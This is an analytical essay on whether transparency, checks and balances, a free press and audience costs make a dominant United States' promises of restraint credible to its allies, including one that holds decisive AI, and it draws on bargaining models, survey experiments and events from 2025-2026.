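# Can open government make a powerful state's self-restraint credible? American institutions, secrecy and decisive AI

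## Why a powerful state finds it hard to promise restraint

A commitment is credible when others believe that its maker will keep it even when breaking it becomes tempting. Governments constantly make commitments to one another in treaties, communiqués and speeches, but no higher authority enforces the terms. This problem is greatest when a leading state, meaning one with far more power than its partners, promises not to coerce them. The weaker partners depend on that restraint but cannot force it, so they have to judge whether the leading state will keep its promise when it would benefit from coercion.

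A long-standing argument in international relations holds that a democracy's promises should be more credible than an autocrat's, because legislatures, courts, elections and a free press can block a breach, expose it or make the government suffer for it. The United States is the main case, as the leading state among the industrial democracies since 1945. A government that controls decisive AI, meaning AI that would let it impose its will on other states and keep that position, is a harder case for this argument. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the inability to make believable promises adds to the risk of war even before any state has such AI.

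### The commitment problem

The standard explanation for this difficulty comes from research on the causes of war. War is costly, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should both prefer to settle on roughly those terms without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fail to do so. Part of the answer is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and has reason to misstate it. The other part is the commitment problem, in which both sides may like a settlement today, but one of them will have reason to break it later and nobody will be there to stop it.

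Fearon's model has two states, A and B, dividing something of value, such as territory, in one period after another. In each period A makes a demand, and B either gives way or fights. A's chance of winning a war starts low and then rises for good. Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B would rather concede than fight over, and B knows this from the start. B therefore compares a war now, at good odds, with one comfortable period followed by a long run of poor ones. B fights when

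δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of victory before and after the shift, c_B is B's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both states give to the next period relative to the present one.

Suppose that the prize is worth 1 in each period and δ is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. Suppose also that each side loses 1 by fighting, and that A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 now to 0.8 later. B can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 if it fights at once. If B waits, it gets at most 1 now and a tenth of the prize in every later period, because A will demand the other nine-tenths. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9 to B. So B fights, and A can expect only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. If A could bind itself to take only three-tenths of the prize forever, A would have 3 and B would have 7, and both would do better than in the war. A would willingly sign such a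 deal, but B has no reason to believe that A would keep it.

The problem comes from the position A will be in, and it arises even if A is not aggressive by nature and B does not misread A. Fearon assumes that the two understand each other's motives perfectly. Before 1914, Russian leaders who feared an attack by Austria and Germany might have wished to promise that they would not push too hard in the Balkans. But the promise was not worth making, because once Russia had grown stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy, and Russia would have been drawn into one. (Fearon does not think that this reasoning produced the First World War on its own.) The Finnish case of 1939 is closer to the relation between a great power and a small neighbour. Stalin seems to have thought some tiny Finnish islands necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused to cede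 them, largely because the Finns did not trust him to refrain from using them to gain more, and a war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict, from preventive wars to coups. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that peace would save. In the simplest version, with patient states, the condition is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the growing state's chance of victory and d is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a jump of more than 25 percentage points is enough. States can bargain through smaller shifts, but after a large and rapid one, the most the rising side can credibly offer is less than the other side can get by fighting first.

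Powell also lists settings in which parties cannot commit themselves, including anarchy among states, the absence of the rule of law, and "the inability of one Congress to bind another". The last of these suggests that domestic institutions may not solve the problem, because a later Congress can repeal a law that restrains a president.

Unlike the states in these models, an ally such as Denmark is not going to launch a preventive war against the United States. But an ally with doubts can refuse bases, withhold intelligence, arm itself separately or look for other partners. These steps do less damage than a war, but they have the same cause and also waste something that both sides could have kept. Fearon mentions a way out, which is for the rising state to give away or limit some of its new strength. It may gain by doing so, since that can spare it an attack. In the classical European balance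 of power, governments expected a state that gained territory to let the others have compensating gains.

### Ikenberry's theory of strategic restraint

In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry (1998) sought to explain why the American alliances had survived the end of the Soviet threat. Neorealists, who explain world politics by the distribution of power among states, had expected the alliances to decline once that threat disappeared. Ikenberry argued that they survived because international institutions had bound their members together, including the United States, and because the United States had practised "strategic restraint", limiting its own use of power.

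Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000) sets out the full theory in a study of the settlements that follow great wars. The winner of such a war suddenly has much more power and must decide how to use it. It can dominate other states by using its strength to win every later dispute, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary lead into a lasting order that they accept. Weaker and defeated states hesitate to accept such an order because they fear that the victor will dominate or abandon them anyway. So the victor offers to limit how it uses its power through institutions that are hard to leave, and in return the weaker states accept its leadership and bind themselves to the institutions too. The victor gives up some gains now for a position that lasts longer and takes less force to maintain.

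Ikenberry compares the resulting order to a constitution. A party that loses an election under a working constitution has not lost everything, because the rules restrict the winner and the loser will have another chance. Such orders, in the book's phrase, "limit the returns to power". Alliances can provide some of the same restraint between states, because potential rivals that join one can see and influence each other's military planning.

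On this account, democracies are better able to make the trade because the institutions that link them are "stickier" than those that link other states. *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* (Ikenberry, 2001) explains why in more detail. The separation of powers makes it harder for any one leader to turn abruptly or aggressively on other states, and the press and competing parties provide a steady supply of information about what the government intends to do. Foreign governments can also influence the system from within, which is why Deudney and Ikenberry call the American order a penetrated hegemony.

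The historical evidence for the link with democracy is only suggestive. Ikenberry compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. In 1815 Britain tried to build binding institutions, but a general security guarantee failed, chiefly because the states involved were not democracies and could not commit themselves. The erratic personal diplomacy of Tsar Alexander of Russia showed this most clearly. In 1945 the leading Western states were democracies and the institutions took hold. The 1919 settlement fits less well, because the main Western powers were also democracies and a bargain was within reach, yet it collapsed. Ikenberry attributes this to Woodrow Wilson's stubborn convictions and to missed opportunities, which may be right, but it means that democracy was not enough. The Cold War may also explain the success after 1945, since it gave the allies a common enemy, and Ikenberry concedes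 that this makes it hard to judge how much institutions contributed before 1989.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the decade after the Soviet collapse, when the alliances survived without their enemy, but this too has rival explanations. Some realists argued that American power had become too great for anyone to usefully balance against. Ikenberry's later article credits American geography, military protection and the role of the dollar as well as democratic institutions. The historian Roland, reviewing the book, thought it did more to defend a school of theory than to rethink the history of the settlements. The logic of the trade is still persuasive, and later writers have had to answer that logic more than the three cases.

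Ikenberry holds that a wider gap in power makes a settlement easier, because the victor has more to offer and the weaker states have more reason to want a deal. This is in tension with Fearon and Powell, in whose bargaining models a large jump in power makes the strong side's promise hard to believe. Both can be true, because weaker states want assurance most when the leading state is least able to give it by word alone. Whether they get it depends on how tightly institutions bind that state. Ikenberry acknowledges that the United States after 1945 tried to lock other states in while leaving itself as free as possible.

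### The checks in the American system

The American president, elected every four years, commands the armed forces and conducts diplomacy. Congress, made up of the House of Representatives and the Senate, passes laws, approves spending and can declare war. Its committees question officials and demand documents, and it can impeach a president and remove them from office. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, but presidents also make many agreements with other countries without that vote, known as executive agreements. The federal courts, headed by the Supreme Court, can rule the acts of the other two branches unlawful. Inspectors general investigate waste and abuse inside the departments. Outside the government there is a press that the Constitution protects from censorship, an opposition party, and an electorate that chooses the whole House and about a third of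 the Senate every two years. In political science, a veto point is an institution whose consent is needed to change policy, and a veto player is the person or body that holds the veto.

### Restraint promises and performance promises

Weaker states can fear both domination and abandonment by a leading state, which needs a different promise to guard against each. A restraint promise commits it not to do something, such as coerce an ally, while a performance promise commits it to keep doing something, such as defend an ally or share a technology. Ikenberry offers binding institutions as a remedy for both fears, but the two promises need different vetoes. Somebody other than the president must be able to block an action to make a restraint promise firm, and to block withdrawal from the commitment to make a performance promise firm.

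For most of the period since 1945, American allies worried more that the United States would leave than that it would dominate them. Ikenberry notes that the country is far from the other great powers and that many governments thought it more likely to leave. When Secretary of State George Marshall announced aid for Europe in June 1947, British foreign minister Ernest Bevin's first reaction was reportedly relief that the Americans would not retreat to their own hemisphere, as they had after the First World War.

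Congress has protected this performance promise by law. A provision passed in 2023, now in the U.S. Code as *Limitation on withdrawal from the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, forbids the president to "suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw" the United States from the North Atlantic Treaty unless two-thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes an act to allow it. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, it is the first and so far only statute to bar a president from leaving a treaty unilaterally. Its force in a real dispute is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* records that presidents came during the twentieth century to claim an independent power to withdraw from treaties. The drafters expected a dispute and, as the legal site Lawfare explains, chose wording to give Congress the strongest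 possible position for a challenge in court. The statute also covers only formal steps, so a president who stayed in the alliance but sent no troops when an ally called for them would seem to break the promise without violating the statute.

The case of Greenland, a territory of Denmark, concerns restraint. Denmark is a member of NATO, so it already benefited from the law against withdrawal in January 2026, when reports appeared that President Donald Trump had openly weighed taking the island by force. But that law did not cover an attack. Members of the House responded with a bill against unauthorised military action on NATO allies, as the Office of Rep. Marc Veasey announced in *Rep. Veasey, Helsinki Commissioner, Cosponsors Bipartisan Legislation to Block Unauthorized Military Action* (2026). On 13 January 2026, senators introduced a bill that would limit the use of money to assert control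 over an ally's territory. According to LegiPlex's summary of the *NATO Unity Protection Act* (2026), the Defense and State Departments could not spend their funds to blockade, occupy or fight on such territory unless the ally itself or NATO's governing council approved.

The sponsors wanted to give Congress a veto over military action, like the veto over withdrawal it had created in 2023. Without the new veto, Denmark had to rely on Congress's general war powers, and presidents have often used force without a declaration of war. Denmark also negotiated, and on 19 November 2026 its parliament unanimously ratified a security agreement with the United States on Greenland, hoping to end the standoff (Jacobsen and Little, 2026, *Denmark ratifies Trump deal over Greenland, hoping to end conflict*).

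A veto can even strengthen one promise while weakening the other. If no president could send forces abroad without a vote in Congress, Denmark would have less to fear from American troops, but Estonia would have less reason to count on them to come. So the effect of American institutions on a promise's credibility depends on whether the promise is to hold back or to carry on.

### When a promise holds

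A simple inequality helps to keep the parts of the argument apart. It is a simplification, much cruder than Fearon's model or Powell's, and neither of them uses it. A promise holds when

r × g ≤ q × c

The left side is a government's expected gain from trying to break its promise, where g is the gain from a successful breach and r is the chance that the breach gets past the checks. The right side is its expected loss, where c is the punishment and q is the chance that others expose the attempt and punish it. Both r and q run from 0 to 1, and g and c are on the same scale.

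The punishment follows any attempt, whether or not it succeeds. A president who orders the seizure of an ally's territory and is stopped by a court has still frightened the ally and given the opposition a political issue. This assumption matters because if only successful breaches drew punishment, r would appear on both sides and cancel out, and a veto would defeat some attempts but do nothing to deter them.

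In the base case, no institution can block the breach, so r = 1. Suppose the gain is 5, the chance of exposure and punishment is 0.8, and the punishment is 10. These figures are invented, and only the relations between them matter. The government can expect to gain 1 × 5 = 5 and to lose 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the promise holds through fear of the consequences alone. It would stop holding if the gain rose above 8 or the chance of exposure and punishment fell below 0.5. A veto that stopped half of all attempts would cut the expected gain to 2.5 and leave a much wider margin.

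Institutions that can refuse or forbid act on r. In the American system these are mainly the courts and Congress, which acts through its laws and its control of money. The press, congressional committees, inspectors general and the opposition party act on q by finding out what the government has done and telling others. Voters act on c when they turn a president or a party out of office, as do Congress when it impeaches a president or blocks the rest of a president's programme, and foreign partners when they withdraw their cooperation. Some institutions act on more than one term. For example, a committee hearing can reveal a breach and lead to a vote that stops it.

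The inequality treats the government as a single calculating actor, but the leader who enjoys the gain may not be the one who bears the consequences. It also describes whether a promise will hold, not whether it is credible. To be credible, a promise must rest on terms the weaker partner can judge from outside, and this applies to all four. A government that would keep its word may still fail to convince its partners if they cannot see what restrains it.

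Domestic institutions affect the gain, g, less than any other term. It depends mostly on how much stronger the leading state is than everyone else, and the most direct way to lower it is Fearon's remedy of giving some strength away. The terms also change after the promise is made. Under the power shift problem, a state that later becomes far stronger may have more to gain from breaking its promise and less to fear from punishment. Under the type shift problem, a new leader, or an old one changed by power, may want things that the original government did not.

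## How open government lets partners see and influence policy

A partner that fears a change of leader or a change of mind in Washington wants to learn of it early and to influence what follows. Open government can help with both. Foreign officials can find out what an American administration plans, who opposes it and how strong the opposition is. They can also try to change the plan, because power is spread among many people they can approach. In the inequality, information raises q, the chance that others expose and punish a breach, while influence can lower r, the chance that the breach gets past the checks. A partner may have one without the other. For example, it may watch a hostile policy take shape for months without being able to change it.

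### What partners can learn

Most of the information partners get is routine. A president who wants to build up forces somewhere usually has to ask Congress for money, officials have to defend the request before committees, and the other party has a motive to criticize it in front of reporters. Foreign embassies follow all of this. Ikenberry (2005), in *Power and liberal order*, argues that this regular process, with its many participants, "reduces surprises" and so lets other states plan long-term relationships with the United States.

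The political scientist Charles Lipson argues more broadly in *Reliable Partners* (2003) that constitutional democracies have a "contracting advantage", an unusual ability to settle conflicts with one another through lasting agreements. Part of the reason, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' description of the book, is that outsiders can scrutinise democratic politics, so a democracy cannot easily bluff, deceive or attack by surprise. Lipson accepts that this openness weakens a democracy's bargaining position.

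Earlier research treated a state's friendly tone as cheap talk, assuming that a hostile state could adopt it without giving anything up. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) disputes that assumption. A government that secretly means to exploit its partners still has to plan, which requires officials and agencies to communicate. Outsiders may find out and punish it. To prevent that, the government must monitor its staff and restrict who may talk to whom, which can make the policy itself much worse. So the harder it is to hide policymaking, the more a partner can conclude from the absence of hostile signs.

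Finding no evidence of a secret plan should reassure an ally more when such a plan would probably be exposed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ally thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the American government is secretly planning to coerce it. If such a plan would be exposed four times out of five and none has been, the ally can lower its estimate to about 5 per cent. If the plan would be exposed only one time in ten, the ally can lower its estimate only to about 18 per cent.

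Constraint, as well as information, might explain why democracies behave differently in disputes, since elections and vetoes may make it politically harder for their leaders to go to war. Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, looked for evidence that would distinguish the two explanations. Both were designed to explain why democracies do not fight one another, so counting wars does not help. Schultz modelled a crisis in which one state demands something that another holds and threatens force. The second state gives way or resists, and if it resists, the first must back down or fight. If constraint matters most, targets should suspect that a democracy's threats are empty and resist more often. If information matters most, democracies will bluff less because their opposition parties can expose weak support for a war, so targets should resist less often.

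In data on militarised disputes from 1816 to 1980, targets were less likely to respond with force when the challenger was a democracy. The difference was about as large as that between facing a minor power and a major one. Schultz partially tested whether this was because democracies pick on states that are unlikely to resist, and tentatively ruled that out. The result supports the view that democratic institutions inform other states over the view that they constrain governments, though Schultz does not regard it as conclusive.

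Schultz studied threats and found that a democracy's threats are more effective. The openness that makes an American assurance easier for a weaker partner to believe would therefore also make an American ultimatum harder for it to dismiss. Schultz's reasoning about opposition parties is the part that applies best to promises. These parties compete with the government for votes and have little reason to support it out of kindness, so a foreign government can learn something when they do. A promise of restraint will probably survive the next election if both American parties endorse it, but it may last only until then if the opposition attacks it.

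### Penetrated hegemony and who gets access

In *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, Deudney and Ikenberry (1999) argue that Western Europe and Japan had less reason to resist American dominance because they could take part in making American policy. They offer this as an explanation of why these allies did not combine against the United States, when realist theory expects weaker states to combine against a dominant one. Authority in the American system is so dispersed that a foreign government that fails to persuade one department can try another, or a committee of Congress. Many firms, officials and experts also carry allied views into Washington and American views out. Deudney and Ikenberry argue that the lack of a strong central authority over foreign policy, which some realists had criticised, made consensual leadership possible.

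They also think that constant contact changes what each side wants and narrows their differences. If so, influence affects r and also lowers g, the gain from a breach, because officials who have come to share a partner's view gain less by overriding it. This is plausible, but hard to distinguish from a case in which the two sides agreed from the beginning.

Deudney and Ikenberry's main example outside Europe is Japan. Representatives of Japanese companies had extensive access to policymaking in Washington and could influence decisions, particularly on trade. American companies had no comparable access in Tokyo. Deudney and Ikenberry regard this imbalance as useful because it partly made up for Japan's subordinate position in the alliance and helped the Japanese live with American power.

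But the example also suggests that access is unequal. The Japanese who benefited were large companies with money to spend on representation, and they mostly influenced trade policy. It does not follow that Japan could have stopped an American decision about war, or that a poorer ally could have done as well on any issue. A small state may be free to approach the same offices, but it cannot afford the same lawyers and lobbyists. Partners can also lobby against one another, so one partner's success may mean American pressure on another.

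Foreign influence also provokes resentment at home. One work Deudney and Ikenberry cite on Japanese access is a Pat Choate book subtitled *How Japan Manipulates America's Political and Economic System*. They concede that such access is a weakness from the American state's standpoint, and a government that sees it that way can close some of the channels.

### The settlement after 1945

Access to Washington is supposed to work together with co-binding, Deudney and Ikenberry's term for states locking one another into institutions that limit them all. The main example of both is the order that the United States and its allies built after 1945. In a 2005 article, Ikenberry adds a second bargain to the trade of American restraint for allied acceptance. The United States offered protection and access to its markets and technology, and its partners provided diplomatic and logistical support.

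NATO, founded in 1949, was the most important of the binding institutions. Deudney and Ikenberry stress that it went far beyond an ordinary alliance, because its members planned their forces together, created international military commands and set up a permanent process for reaching decisions. It was meant to restrain Germany and tie the United States to Europe, as well as to deter the Soviet Union. The European Coal and Steel Community also bound its members, by pooling the heavy industries they would have needed to fight one another.

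Trachtenberg (2025), in *The Rules-Based International Order*, finds much of this account hard to reconcile with the historical record. President Franklin Roosevelt's wartime plan was for the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and possibly China to police the world while every other country, even France, remained disarmed. This was very different from a bargain among democracies. Ikenberry can answer that the order took shape over several years, and his later books describe a "rolling" process, so Roosevelt's intentions do not settle whether the account is right.

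Trachtenberg's evidence about how the alliance worked in practice is more damaging. During the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1962, American officials planned with Britain and France for the possibility that access to the city would be cut off, but were prepared to act alone if the other two would not act. The United States had set up its own military command in Europe early on, partly so that it could act alone, and NATO's procedures did not prevent it from doing so.

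The allies did frustrate American plans on other occasions. In late 1950 the United States threatened not to send combat forces to the Continent unless the Europeans accepted the rapid rearmament of West Germany. They did not cooperate, and Washington had to change course. In 1954 France declined to ratify the treaty for a European Defence Community, which the Eisenhower administration strongly wanted. Trachtenberg attributes these outcomes to the allies' political weight. The United States needed them to build an effective counterweight to Soviet power in Europe, so it could not dictate to them. If that is right, a partner's influence lasts only as long as the leading state needs something the partner can withhold.

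French president Charles de Gaulle went further and called NATO a sham that disguised Europe's dependence on the United States. Trachtenberg disagrees, and thinks the alliance gave countries such as France more freedom. It strengthened the American commitment to defend Europe, so they could quarrel with Washington without much fear of being abandoned. This firm performance promise gave weaker partners some protection against pressure, even though it did not directly limit what the United States could do.

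Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, had already questioned the theory behind the case. He argued that an institution would have to be independent of the United States to bind it, but that an institution independent of the strongest state would lack the power to bind that state. In the correspondence that Jervis, Nau and Schweller published the following year as *Institutionalized Disagreement*, Schweller noted that after the Cold War the United States had rushed to enlarge NATO and had sent troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans, which did not look like the conduct of a state constrained by others. He thought the alliances had survived because the other industrial democracies trusted American intentions. That is only partly reassuring, because those intentions can change with a president.

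Robert Jervis gave the best defence of institutions in that exchange. He granted Schweller's main point, that institutions are too weak to stop a powerful state's leaders once they have decided to break the rules. But institutions may have affected what those leaders want and can do long before then. Officials get used to cooperating, groups that benefit from an institution grow up around it, and some options become unavailable because nobody prepared them. Germany has no nuclear weapons, for example, partly because NATO had met many of West Germany's needs for security and status in other ways. Jervis admitted, however, that the United States is powerful and insular enough to resist much of this influence, so his argument is weakest for the United States, even though its restraint matters most.

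Schweller suggested a test of whether institutions slowly reshape their members. If they do, members should depart from the rules less often as the decades pass, even when the leading state is in decline. Events since then give little support to Jervis's side of the debate, the idea that restraint becomes a habit. Ikenberry wrote in 2005 that the Bush administration's war on terrorism and its invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq had deeply unsettled much of the world. *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) described the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. The test is imperfect because it is debatable whether American power was declining in those years.

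In his 2005 article, Ikenberry in effect answers Schweller, while again conceding that the United States was reluctant to bind itself. He argues that the working relationships that grew up around the institutions made American power more predictable and let partners make themselves heard. This is easier to defend than the claim that rules bound the United States, but it implies that partners have little recourse if a president stops valuing the relationships.

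### When openness misleads or alarms

All of this assumes that partners who can see more will understand more. Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord challenged that assumption in *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), a study of seven crises from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. Neither side wanted war in any of the crises, but four led to war. According to The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the study, *Too Much Information*, transparency often made the crisis worse.

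One case is the June 1967 war between Israel and Egypt. Israel was the open society, and Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had plenty of information about it. The press emphasised Israeli leaders' most belligerent statements but also reported that Israelis were divided over how to respond. Nasser concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain. With so much material to choose from, he could find support for whatever he already believed.

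Two open societies can also confuse each other. When Britain and France clashed over the Upper Nile in 1898, newspapers in both countries reported unauthorised opinions, played up threats and played down conciliatory remarks. Leaders kept up secret diplomatic exchanges and shielded themselves from public pressure. The two countries avoided war only because France accepted a humiliating defeat.

Finel and Lord's cases are all crises, so they cannot include disputes that openness kept from becoming crises by clearing up a misunderstanding early. The cases also involve adversaries under time pressure, whereas an ally with an embassy in Washington and years of experience is better placed to tell a senator's outburst from a change of policy.

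Still, noise weakens the inference an ally can draw, even though it adds to the amount of information. In the earlier calculation, the ally started with a 20 per cent suspicion, and a hostile plan had an 80 per cent chance of coming to light. Suppose that a well-meaning American government also produces alarming talk half the time because its politicians compete for attention. If the ally hears such talk, its suspicion should rise only to about 29 per cent. If it hears none, its suspicion should fall to about 9 per cent instead of 5.

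Openness may also reveal unwelcome information. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Limits of Transparency* reports Lord's argument in a later book that some disputes come from real conflicts of interest, which disclosure will not remove. Lord adds that more knowledge of other states' military capabilities can reveal weakness and encourage the strong to attack the weak. This is a particular risk for a small ally that shares its defence plans with a much larger one. Openness about violations can also weaken rules. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, an article on publicity and international order, cites older work in sociology on how some rules survive partly because people do not see how often others break them.

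In February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance publicly told the Munich Security Conference that the threat to Europe that worried him most came from within. Trachtenberg recounts that Friedrich Merz, soon to be Germany's chancellor, spoke of an "epochal rupture" with the United States. Denmark learned of the danger to Greenland because the president discussed it openly. Openness didn't make American promises more credible in either case, but it gave the partners time. Denmark could negotiate, and senators could draft a bill to withhold the money, before anything had happened.

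So transparency helps partners judge a promise, though they may judge it unfavourably. Lord still considers transparency good for international politics on balance, because it makes governments more accountable and often helps the weak against the strong. A state that intends to keep its word benefits from transparency. Its partners benefit whether or not it intends to, provided they can act on what they learn.

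### The press as a source for foreigners in 2025 and 2026

Foreign governments learn much of what they know about American policy from reporters. Schultz summarises an argument by the political scientist Eric Siegel that outsiders can learn from a free press about a state's military capabilities, its preferences and the strength of domestic opposition. The effect of the press is hard to measure separately from that of elections, because countries with competitive elections usually have a free press too. In one comparison Schultz cites, indicators of the two overlapped in 86 per cent of cases. The United States in 2025 and 2026 is therefore an interesting case, because its elections continued while the government made military reporting harder.

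In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department told Pentagon reporters to accept new rules or lose their entry badges. The rules allowed the department to treat journalists as security risks for soliciting information it had not approved for release, even unclassified information. Nearly all the major American news organisations, including Fox News, refused to sign, and their reporters handed in their badges in mid-October. The New York Times sued in December. In March 2026 Paul Friedman, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled that central parts of the policy violated the Constitution.

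On 14 January 2026, the FBI searched the Virginia home of Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson and took a phone and two laptops as part of an investigation into a contractor suspected of mishandling classified material. In February, a magistrate judge decided that the court, not prosecutors, would examine the devices.

Reporters kept uncovering things the government had not announced, and allied governments could read their stories. On 28 November 2025, about six weeks after reporters returned their Pentagon press badges, The Washington Post reported that American forces attacking a suspected drug boat in the Caribbean that September had struck it a second time and killed survivors of the first strike. The White House confirmed the second strike within days, and the armed services committees in both houses of Congress began inquiries.

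Losing a desk in the Pentagon evidently did not stop such reporting, which depended on officials willing to talk. The search of a reporter's home may do more harm. If sources expect investigators to read a journalist's messages, fewer will come forward, and q will fall even though newspapers can still print what they learn. Court rulings can limit the damage, but they come weeks or months later, and frightened sources may stop talking before then.

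## How voters and elites punish a broken promise

Reporters can tell the public that a president has broken a promise, but this will deter a president only if somebody punishes the breach. Political scientists call the penalty a leader suffers for going back on a public commitment an audience cost. The audience at home consists of voters and elites, meaning the legislators, officials and party leaders whose support a president needs. Foreign governments can also punish a breach by trusting the country less. In the inequality, c includes all these punishments, and q includes the chance that anyone imposes them.

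### How an audience cost works

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a public crisis as a contest of endurance between two leaders. Each can attack, raise the stakes or give in at any time. A leader who gives in incurs an audience cost, which rises the longer the confrontation lasts, so backing down may eventually be worse for the leader than fighting. An opponent who sees this has reason to concede, because the threat is no longer a bluff.

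Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader would lose 6 by fighting and 4 by conceding. The leader would rather concede, so the opponent can wait. If a public threat adds 3 to the political loss from conceding, the leader would lose 7 by conceding and would rather fight. Fearon expected democracies to do well in such contests because voters can remove their leaders. In a 1997 article, Fearon called this use of public threats "tying hands" and distinguished it from "sinking costs", such as the expense of mobilising troops, which a leader bears whatever happens next. Tying hands imposes no penalty if the leader keeps the commitment, so it should suit a government that intends to restrain itself.

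The same mechanism could make a leading state keep a promise of restraint. If a president publicly promises not to coerce an ally and later coerces it, voters and elites have to learn what happened, recognise it as a breach, blame the president for it, and act on that blame in opinion polls, in Congress or at an election. If any of these steps fails, the president faces little punishment. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four is about 41 per cent. That is below the 50 per cent needed for the promise to hold in the earlier example, where the gain from breaking it was 5 and the punishment was 10.

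Fearon built the theory for threats. Researchers have paid much less attention to promises of restraint, which they call assurances. But Pauly (2024) points out in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* that even a threat needs an assurance to work, because the target must believe that it will escape punishment if it complies.

Several of the steps are harder to complete for an assurance. When a president threatens to defend a country and no troops arrive, everyone can see it. An assurance has no deadline, and a president can coerce an ally through tariffs or withheld intelligence while denying that this is coercion. Some pressure is secret, and Potter and Baum (2010) stress in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that the public has no reliable way to learn about foreign policy without a free press. Voters' incentives also differ. A leader who backs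 down from a threat gives up whatever was in dispute, which can anger both voters who wanted it and voters who value consistency. But a leader who breaks an assurance usually gains something that voters may like.

### What survey experiments have found

Audience costs are hard to observe in real crises. Leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid commitments they might have to break, so the heaviest penalties rarely occur. Researchers have therefore turned to experiments in which people read randomly assigned stories about a president.

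Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, provided the first direct evidence of this kind. Respondents read that a foreign country had invaded its neighbour. When the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing, approval was 16 percentage points lower than when the president had said from the start that the United States would stay out. Tomz found a penalty in many versions of the story, with different motives and interests at stake. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objected that this did not settle whether democratic threats are credible, because Tomz had not compared the penalty with the political damage of going to war. For a promise of restraint, the penalty would need to be compared with the political benefit of breaking the promise.

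Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In*, extended Tomz's experiment to a promise not to use force. In the summer of 2014 they recruited 2,226 Americans online and divided them into six groups, who all read about a similar invasion. The president either threatened to send forces or said that the country would stay out, and then either sent forces or did not. In two groups, the president justified a change of course with new information about American interests, and military experts agreed.

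| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval if the president cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | – |
| Would send forces | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Would send forces | Sent forces | 53% | – |
| Would stay out | Sent forces | 41% | 51% |

Levy and colleagues isolated the effect of inconsistency by comparing presidents who ended up doing the same thing. The penalty was 22 points for breaking a threat and 12 for breaking a promise to stay out. When the president cited new information, the penalty for the broken promise fell to about 2 points, which could easily be chance. Even without an explanation, respondents were more willing to assume that presidents had learned something new when they went in than when they backed out. Levy and colleagues also suspect that many people took the promise to mean only that the country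 would stay out for now.

The 12-point penalty may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (Takei and Paolino, 2022) repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 and again found a penalty for empty threats, but none for breaking a promise to stay out. However, a separate experiment by the political scientist Kai Quek found that people do punish a leader for violating a commitment to peace. Overall, the evidence for a penalty is much stronger for broken threats than for broken promises of restraint.

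An ally would also be relying on a different kind of promise from the one in the experiment, where the president was speaking to Americans at least as much as to foreigners and broke the promise to help a country under attack. Americans might object much more strongly to coercing Denmark, but they might object just as strongly if no president had ever promised not to. In that case, their opposition would still protect Denmark and count towards c, but it would not be an audience cost because the promise would have added nothing to it.

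### Punishment from abroad

Other governments can punish a broken promise by refusing to believe the next one. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) studied how people judge a foreign power's assurances by asking 1,028 Americans, in March 2018, to act as policy advisers in an imagined crisis. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and said it looked forward to peaceful relations. The researchers varied which side had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed for more. They then asked how likely China was to challenge American forces even if the United States gave in.

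Chinese superiority lowered trust in the assurance by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, while a record of restraint raised it by about 0.35. The record seemed to help a strong China as much as a weak one. It also made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand. So a powerful state is trusted less when it promises restraint, but it can partly make up for this by showing restraint, and it then has a reputation to lose. However, China's superiority in this story was only regional, and the respondents were ordinary citizens.

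The version of China that had broken its deal had also behaved more aggressively, so that experiment could not isolate the effect of the broken promise. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei 2025) held the behaviour constant. In May 2024, 1,515 Americans read about a massive military build-up in the 2030s by either China or Japan. Half of them also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This lowered the share who would probably believe the country's future commitments by 18 percentage points for China but only 5 for Japan, and the drop for Japan could be due to chance. On a finer scale, the loss for Japan was statistically clear but still less than half as large as China's. Respondents who read about the broken commitment were about as willing to work with either government as those who did not.

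Takei argues that people excuse an ally more readily than a rival. If other countries' citizens do the same, the United States could break a promise to one ally without losing much trust among the rest. But a stronger Japan makes Americans safer, while an American move against Denmark would make people in other small allied countries wonder whether they were next, so they would probably be less forgiving.

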